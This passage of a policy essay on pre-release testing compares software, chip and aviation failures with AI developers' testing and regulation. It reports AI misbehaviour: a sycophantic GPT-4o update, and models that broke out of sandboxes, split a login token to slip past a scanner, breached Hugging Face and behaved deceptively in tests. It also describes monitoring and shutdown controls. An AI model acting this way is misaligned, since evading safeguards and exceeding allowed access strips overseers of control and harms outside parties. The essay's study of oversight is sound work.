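The company detected the problem quickly and withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but those that had already crashed were restarting over and over, and there was no quick way to restore them. About 99% of the usual number of computers were online by 29 July, ten days later.

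If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped there. Making the other customers wait an hour would probably have reduced their protection only slightly. A better test could have prevented even those crashes, because a specific value in the 21st field was enough to trigger the fault. CrowdStrike now tests every field with a specific value, tests each new file before sending it out, and releases the files in stages. The outage is a good reason to release in stages, though it doesn't show that some failures appear only in real use.

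### A model that agreed too much

In April 2025, OpenAI's trial on a small group made a bad update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, look good. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI described what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

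The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of behaviour. In an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one among real users, the small group with the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", though they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk and had researchers working on related problems, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured it. The company decided to release the update based on the good test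 results, despite the testers' unease.

The A/B test was a weak check because it partly relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new training had rewarded the model for improving those ratings. A larger trial with the same measures might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and this reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback restored the software, but it couldn't undo anything people had done on the model's advice.

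Defenders of iterative deployment can point out that OpenAI learned from real use. The company says one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. But OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so it was an obvious thing to test for. The company has since promised to add such a test, and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

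### When there is no way back

OpenAI could withdraw the update because GPT-4o ran on computers under its control. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can run or change the model. This helps researchers and gives more people access to powerful tools. But as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, developers can't recall the weights afterwards, and users can get around the built-in safeguards by training the model further.

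In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and posted copies elsewhere. Releasing the weights to 1% of users first would not have helped much, because a single person can share them with everyone else.

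A developer can offer a model through its own service for a while before publishing the weights. This would reveal many ordinary faults, but not what people could make the model do by retraining it. OpenAI accepts that anyone sharing the weights of increasingly capable models should first consider how a malicious user could modify them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes research on making models reliably "unlearn" dangerous abilities and on tracing harmful models already in circulation.

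Even when the developer keeps the weights, some harms can't be reversed. If a model teaches someone to make a weapon, switching the model off doesn't remove the knowledge. The arithmetic of staged release also depends on the first 1% of users resembling the rest, but an attacker who hears that a new version has weaker safeguards can keep opening accounts until one gets that version. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, releasing to only 1% of users may still be too risky.

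### Before the public gets access

During internal deployment, the first people exposed are usually the developer's own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave it to a limited number of employees and monitored what it did. In one test, the company told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions said to post them to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results publicly. In another case, a scanner blocked it from using a login token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running.

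OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless by itself. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. The company concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

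This is probably the best evidence for iterative deployment, because existing tests had missed the behaviour, few people had access, and OpenAI could stop the model. Even so, OpenAI could not fully undo the GitHub post. It closed the post quickly, but other people had already copied the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from a rival company's model, Claude Opus 4.7. The method was only a way to train a small model in fewer steps, but a stolen password could have spread the same way.

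thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises OpenAI for pausing the model but doubts that the fixes are enough. He argues that iterative deployment can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, and is dangerous if they only patch each new symptom. OpenAI's changes included some of both. Better memory for instructions addresses one cause of the failures, while a monitor catches bad behaviour without removing the model's tendency towards it.

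The day after publishing its account, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any stage of a release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

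In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended its monitoring to more training and testing. The new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If they can't rule out a serious problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. The pause could therefore come an hour after detection, which is as long as the earlier model needed to find the weakness in its sandbox.

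Monitoring also uses a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. Outsiders have little way to check how well it works, because they usually learn about internal failures only when the developer discloses them. Transformer reports that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. In the meantime, the company publicly celebrated a mathematical result by the same model without mentioning the incident.

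## What makes an industry test thoroughly?

Companies test more when a missed failure would cost them a lot, or when someone outside the company can block the product's release. Chip makers test thoroughly mainly because their mistakes are expensive. Aircraft makers can lose even more, and they also need a regulator's permission before anyone can fly in their aircraft. AI developers so far face only weak pressure of both kinds, though governments have begun to increase it.

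### The price of a faulty chip

A chip maker can't send its customers a new circuit over the internet. If the first manufactured chips have a serious fault, the company needs what engineers call a re-spin, which means correcting the design, buying new masks (the stencils used to print the circuit onto silicon) and waiting for a factory to make another batch.

Factories keep their prices confidential, so outsiders can only estimate the cost. A full set of masks costs perhaps $1 million to $2 million for manufacturing processes from the early 2010s, and well over $10 million for the most advanced ones. The new chips take three or four months to arrive, because an advanced chip has around 80 patterned layers and a factory needs a day or more for each. Finding the fault and checking the correction take extra time. Some faults need changes only to the upper layers of wiring, which makes the re-spin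 much cheaper and faster.

The delay can cost more than the masks. A simple textbook model assumes that sales of a product rise steadily to a peak halfway through its life and then fall steadily to zero. A late product starts its climb later, but the market still peaks at the same time. If W is the time from the planned launch to the peak and D is the delay, the share of revenue lost is

D(3W − D) / 2W²

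For a chip with a two-year life, W is 12 months, and a four-month delay loses 44% of the revenue. If the company expected sales of $200 million, it loses about $89 million. This estimate is high because the model assumes that no customer waits, but even a quarter of that loss would pay for most mask sets.

This helps explain why chip companies spend about half their project time on verification even though no law requires it. But their incentive to test ends once more testing would cost more than the failures it would prevent. A company on a tight schedule may decide that a re-spin is cheaper than several more months of simulation.

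Faults cost even more when they reach customers, as Intel learned in 1994. Its Pentium processor looked up digits in a 1,066-entry table to divide numbers, and five entries were missing. Most divisions came out right, but 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel's testers found the fault that summer, and the company planned to correct it in later chips without telling customers. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, then noticed wrong results in his work on prime numbers and told others.

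Intel replied that only one in 9 billion random divisions would give a wrong result, so a typical spreadsheet user would see an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers with the chip but also had a rival processor, estimated that a heavy user would see an error every 24 days, and it stopped shipping those computers. Eight days later, Intel offered a free replacement to anyone who asked. Intel took a charge of $475 million.

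Random testing was a poor way to find this fault before manufacture. By the rule of three, testers need about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing it. A finished Pentium could do that many in about five hours, but a simulator running 1,000 clock cycles per second would take more than 30 years. Intel therefore put much more effort into proving that its arithmetic circuits were correct. In 2009, Roope Kaivola and other Intel engineers reported that they had used proof as the main check on the part of the Core i7 processor that carries out instructions, and had dropped coverage-driven testing of it entirely. The work took about 20 person-years. Intel also began building processors that could load corrections to some of their internal instructions, which let the company repair certain faults after sale.

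No regulator forced Intel to do any of this. Its buyers could see that the answers were wrong, and a large customer could refuse the product.

### Software that needs permission to fly

Airlines can't put passengers on a new type of airliner until a regulator has certified it. For the software on board, regulators in the United States, Europe and Canada rely on the standard DO-178C. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for such software, explains that engineers first work out what would happen if the software failed. The worst effect determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developer has to meet.

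| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests have to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Level B, plus the separate effect of every condition |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Level C, plus every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Level D, plus abnormal inputs and every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | Every requirement |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

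Suppose a program raises the panels that slow an aircraft on landing if the crew has armed them and either the wheels are spinning or they are carrying the aircraft's weight. Two tests are enough for Level B, one in which the panels rise and one in which they don't. At Level A, the tests also have to show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes at least four:

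- Armed, wheels spinning, no weight: the panels rise.
- Not armed, wheels spinning, no weight: they stay down, so arming matters.
- Armed, wheels still, no weight: they stay down, so spinning matters.
- Armed, wheels still, weight on the wheels: they rise, so weight matters.

Testing every combination of three conditions would take eight tests. With ten conditions, it would take 1,024, while the Level A rule requires at least 11.

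The higher levels also require more independent checking. By Rapita's count, someone who did not develop the item must verify 33 of the 71 objectives at Level A, but only 5 of the 26 at Level D. That person can work for the same company as the developer.

Katz and colleagues describe how a whole device gets approval. Collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 led the United States to require collision-avoidance equipment on large aircraft. When engineers wanted to replace TCAS with ACAS X, they had to persuade two standards committees, one American and one European, whose members included regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and the unions of pilots and air traffic controllers. The designers regularly presented their latest results on safety and alerts to the committees. Other groups often evaluate such a device independently, and the committees discuss their findings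 too.

The committees published a standard only after the members agreed. It includes the device's logic as computer code. The FAA then told manufacturers how to build units that meet the standard. Each manufacturer has to show that its unit works safely on a particular type of aircraft before anyone can install it. Regulators also set the training and procedures. Pilots now have to follow the device's advice when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, whereas the crew of one aircraft over Überlingen followed the controller.

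A maker who wanted to skip a test would therefore have to persuade people with different interests. Pilots' unions, for example, care about needless alerts because their members have to respond to them. The process is slow, but between 1970 and 2025, jet traffic grew eightfold while the rate of mid-air collisions fell by a factor of nearly 100, to about one in 650 million flight hours. Some of that decline came from better radar and procedures rather than certification.

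### The 737 MAX

Certification failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added new software, MCAS, that moved the horizontal tail surfaces to push the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. False readings from a single sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

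Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It rated the effect in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly notice the movement and correct it. Because of this rating, Boeing did not have to do the more rigorous analysis required for worse effects.

Boeing had also tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing moved the tail surfaces as MCAS would without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause this movement. In the accidents, the false reading also made the pilot's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. Nobody had tested whether pilots would respond as quickly with all of this happening at once. The Lion Air crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control. Indonesia's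 investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions were wrong even though they followed the industry's guidelines.

Boeing had a warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Boeing did not give the FAA the test result, which the US House Transportation Committee revealed in its 2020 report.

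The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees, who were supposed to act on its behalf but were paid by Boeing. The House committee found that some of them knew about the slow response and did not report it. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. During development, Boeing also increased the maximum distance MCAS could move the tail surfaces in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and important FAA staff did not know. An international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

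Delegation is reasonable because the FAA could hardly employ enough specialists to check every part of every aircraft, and the maker's engineers usually know the design best. But a regulator that depends on the maker for information can't reject something the maker hasn't disclosed. In December 2020, Congress required makers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over which of their employees may act on its behalf.

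The prospect of large losses did not protect passengers either. American airlines could not fly the MAX for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion. But while Boeing was designing the aircraft, it faced certain costs for being cautious and only the possibility of this loss. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots of the older 737 needed simulator training to fly the MAX, so it had a reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

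### What presses on AI developers

AI developers lose less from an ordinary failure than Intel or Boeing did. They can change a model on their own servers within hours, and much of the harm falls on users or other people, who may find it hard to show that a particular answer caused their loss. Developers do risk lawsuits, lost customers and damage to their reputation, but mainly from failures that outsiders can see. Most of the new rules are meant to make failures and tests more visible, and few let anyone stop a release.

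The most detailed rules on testing are the EU's, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary but is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, which is binding. According to the law firm BCLP, developers who sign the code must give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market.

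The code also describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, of testing as appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods, as quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. This is guidance, so it leaves room for shorter tests. External evaluators have often had far less time. In early 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of that model because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. The longest recent period on miclchen's list is the three weeks METR had to evaluate GPT-5 in 2025. The list includes only disclosed periods, but Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) also reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks.

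According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, developers who sign the code must use independent external evaluators unless they show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The first exception could avoid pointless repetition, but Ariane 5's engineers also relied on similarity to an earlier rocket. The second means that a new kind of risk gets the least outside testing, because few people will be qualified to evaluate it.

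Developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, but since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission is currently the closest AI developers have to a regulator that can block a release.

American state laws rely mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The Paypers (2026), a trade publication, reports that the act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and that fines for a first violation go up to $1 million. That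 maximum is less than an average day's revenue for any developer above the threshold. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

An audit can establish whether a company did what it promised, so it is worth more than a published promise alone. But a company that promised little can pass the audit with little testing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, supports the state disclosure laws but says they are no longer sufficient.

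The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), written in May about an earlier White House plan to review new models, objected that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. The same objection applies to the accord unless someone can act on what the auditors find.

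### Testing before the company uses the model

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving regulators that power. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the plan. Frontier developers would have to assess a new model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and national security, and for loss of control. Regulators could block training, internal use or release. Evaluators would also work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks.

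Amodei also wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build the next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for its new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That is half the four weeks described as appropriate for evaluation in the EU's code. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It says the delay helped it move staff to security work, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

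A waiting period does not guarantee testing. Evaluators also need access to the model, computing power and someone who will act on their results. Amodei's waiting period restricts only the building of new models, so staff could use the model for other work from the first day. Wang's proposal, also from November 2026, would prevent this with a minimum test period before internal deployment.

Other people had already argued for earlier testing. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that staff could misuse an unreleased model, someone could steal it, or it could act against its developer's wishes. After the attacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in 2026, MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, called for legal rules on how companies develop and test models. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*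 warns against delaying a public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use, because otherwise the developer can keep using a powerful model that few outsiders have seen.

But testing before internal deployment can miss problems, as OpenAI found when its long-running model broke out of its sandbox. A minimum test period would therefore work best if followed by a small, closely monitored internal trial.

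Congress has considered a narrower power. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, a bill that would license independent organisations to assess developers and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The government would have to show that the danger was imminent, whereas the FAA can refuse an aircraft because its maker has not shown that it is safe.

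### Capture, cost and box-ticking

Regulators can end up serving the companies they regulate, which economists call capture. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes this objection to Amodei's plan in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argues that rules for frontier developers suit companies that can afford large legal teams, and that those companies will write the rules and keep others out. He also complains that Amodei doesn't say how to control the officials who would hold so much power.

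Some people who want stricter rules have similar fears. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model will pose, so companies might continue as before "with a stamp of approval". Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI likes much of the plan but says the only federal bill Anthropic has backed was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar imbalance in OpenAI's proposals, which gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how anyone would measure risk.

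Amodei's plan would exempt smaller companies, which answers part of Le Pogam's complaint. But a start-up that caught up with the leaders would still face rules they had helped to write. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, argues against a single licensing body in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He says that no single agency could deal with such a wide range of risks, and that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on it. He would have private organisations verify developers' safety claims instead. That would spread the power, but a verifier chosen and paid by the developer would be in much the same position as the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning the verifiers and publishing their findings. It could also copy the ACAS X committees and give a say to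 those who would suffer from a failure, such as hospitals and the maintainers of widely used software.

Independence also depends on having people and computers to do the testing. Hatheway notes that private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and hire nearly 70% of new AI PhDs. Without public money, outside evaluators will keep borrowing people and computers from the industry.

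The second objection is cost. Thorough tests use a lot of computing power, and a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A rule that binds all of them would remove most of that disadvantage. It would also cover few companies. The people who drafted the EU code's safety chapter assumed, in a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

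Chinese developers would not be bound by an American law. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, so a wait of two or three months could use up between a sixth and a half of it, and the next generation of models would bring another wait. The loss should be smaller in practice, because companies could keep working with their older models. Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports of AI chips. Whether the remaining loss is justified depends on how likely the wait is to prevent something serious, and people disagree widely about that. Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, thinks the proposed waits are too short to stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

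Companies can also meet every written requirement without making anything safer. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy for its own use. He adds that the major developers already test their models and let outsiders test them, but that this doesn't give the tests any force.

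Aviation has the same weakness. MCAS pushed the nose down exactly as specified. Written rules still help prevent the more ordinary failure of skipping a known test to save time. To catch other failures, evaluators need the freedom to run tests the rules don't require, enough access to learn what the developer already knows, and a regulator who will delay a release when the evaluators find a problem. An evaluator inside Boeing with those powers could have asked for the 2012 simulator results.

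## Does AI development spend too little on testing?

Stanford engineer Mykel Kochenderfer thinks AI development gives testing too little attention. In Stanford HAI's May 2025 interview *The Evolution of Safety*, he says the AI community focuses mainly on building systems, with "relatively little focus" on how to evaluate them rigorously before deployment. In 2024, he and his colleagues offered Stanford's first course on validating safety-critical systems. He also says engineers still rely on brute force, often running huge numbers of simulations before they find a single failure. They need many failures to work out what types there are and how likely each is, so this takes a lot of computation.

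Kochenderfer was talking about a whole field's attention to testing rather than its spending, and he gave no figures. Whether his criticism is fair to the companies that build frontier models depends on how long they test, how much they spend on testing, and whether the results change what they do.

### Six months, then days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 but only days with its newest models. The report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one of the testers, who thought the company should have become more cautious as its models improved.

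The complaint was also about which tests OpenAI ran. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* explains that the company had committed to special tests for misuse, such as making biological weapons. In these tests, experts retrain a model on relevant material to find out how much it could help a determined user. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. In its safety report for o3-mini, for example, OpenAI gave a result for a retrained GPT-4o but none for anything newer. Some testers also worked on checkpoints, which are versions of a model still in development, so they never saw the version released to the public.

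OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems at the time, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Part of this reply is convincing. A computer can run prompts overnight that would take people weeks, and OpenAI spent much of GPT-4's six months making the model safer, so that period was never purely testing time. But automation does little to help an expert who has to get to know a new model and think of ways it could fail. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI would leave out a test it had promised to run. And outsiders can't easily check whether two versions are nearly identical. Google DeepMind made a similar claim in a survey for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies. It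 said that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that it hadn't mentioned them in the summary it published with the model.

OpenAI has since shown that it will sometimes accept a delay. On 20 September 2026, a research model that was supposed to have no internet access found a weakness in how its sandbox looked up web addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. The company has also built a control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. This speeds up only the shutdown itself, because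 someone still has to decide to give the command.

On 28 September, the day before its annual developers' conference, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor.

This is probably the best single piece of evidence against Kochenderfer's charge, because OpenAI's own tests kept a flagship product off the market. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that the company had added two other models to the GPT-6 family the week before, which may have made the delay easier to accept. The 11-day halt is weaker evidence, since OpenAI called it only after a model had got out. Neither event shows how long the company now tests a model that passes.

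Delays also hurt the company that makes them. OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other developers kept to comparable standards, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. Anthropic said its own six-week delay was unrelated to any particular incident.

### Money, computing power and staff

No leading AI developer publishes what it spends on testing. Anthropic had to describe its finances in detail when it prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, but The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the company's draft prospectus gave no figure even for safety research as a whole. Anthropic told investors that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, and that its returns are unclear.

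The company reported that 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. Safety accounted for 12% of the computing power used for research that AI systems carried out themselves.

These percentages are hard to convert into dollar amounts. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. If all of that had gone to research and the July week was typical, safety would have received about $540 million in six months. The true figure must be lower, because much of the $8.95 billion paid to run Claude for customers. Spending on safety also differs from spending on testing, because safety research includes other work, such as studying how models function internally, and Anthropic may count some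 tests of a model's abilities as ordinary development.

A developer can spend a small share of its computing power on testing without neglecting it, because running a test takes much less computation than training a model. As a rule of thumb, training a model on a fragment of text takes about three times as much computation as using it to read or write one. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion fragments, then tests it on 30 million prompts, which gives a 95% chance of catching a failure that happens once in 10 million answers. If each test uses 1,000 fragments, and a judge model of the same size checks every answer, testing takes about a thousandth of the computation that training did. Hardware is less efficient at writing text than at training, so the real figure would be higher, but probably still below 1%. Tests in which agents work for hours take far more computation, and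 so does continuous monitoring.

Cash doesn't seem to be the main limit either. As thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Skilled people and time are harder to buy, so staff numbers would be a more useful measure than money or computing power.

The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff they had on their safety teams. Five of the nine companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, which was "10+". OpenAI listed eight areas of work, and Anthropic and Meta named several teams, but none of them said how many people were involved. Seven outside experts then graded how well each company assesses risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the best grade, a C+, and four companies failed. The institute campaigns for stronger controls on AI, so it isn't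 neutral, but it didn't set the grades itself, and the missing staff numbers don't depend on anyone's opinion.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of four outside "embedded assessors" that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, will have six people inside the company for four months. That is two person-years of work. Intel's engineers spent about 20 person-years verifying one part of a processor. The comparison is a little unfair, because Apollo's work adds to OpenAI's own tests and those of three other organisations. But looking for models that secretly work against their developer is hardly simpler than checking a processor.

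In May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called in the journal *Science* for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That share would have covered much more than testing. It reflected the researchers' priorities, since nobody had worked out how much safety research or testing a frontier model needs.

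No leading developer has reported reaching a third. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of the target, although it measures computing power rather than budgets. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on controlling future, much more capable AI, but Fortune later reported that the team never received it. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in the same month as the call in *Science*. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports his complaint about the company's safety culture.

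### When a test finds a problem

Testing is useful only if someone acts on the results. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, is the most systematic attempt so far to find out whether AI companies do. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports on frontier models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. From the 1,120 findings in these reports, they selected 211 that were based on tests of identifiable models or developers and described a possible safety hazard under the developers' own safety policies.

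Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. The researchers then looked for a public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. To count, the response had to be specific and proportionate to the risk, and the company had to say which finding had prompted it. They found no such response for 154 of the 179, or 86%. Governments and other policymakers had a documented response to 40 of the 211 hazards, but only one case led to binding action.

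The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies failed to respond to warnings, and the true rate could be much lower. A company may fix a problem without announcing it, or fix it in the next model without crediting the people who found it. Developers also have a reason to keep some repairs quiet, because a detailed description could help attackers who use older models. The study does show that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has acted on a warning. An aircraft maker that receives a safety finding from a regulator has to answer it, and the regulator checks the answer. Casper and colleagues recommend similar formal procedures for AI, including follow-up inspections.

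OpenAI's embedded assessors may eventually make its responses easier to follow. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but the agreements in November gave them less. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

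OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. The terms on publication are stronger. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it without independent confirmation only if OpenAI formally vouches for the information, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to do so.

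Some of the criticism comes from people who have worked on the tests. David Robinson, who helped write OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, resigned in autumn 2026 after three and a half years at the company. He explained why in The Atlantic. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he wrote that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care, and that advanced AI needs safeguards more like those in aviation and nuclear power. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him describing a culture that begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He wants AI companies to use more of other industries' safety expertise. He also wants new research, before anyone builds much more capable systems, on how to make sure that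 models behave well when nobody is watching.

OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when needed. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring.

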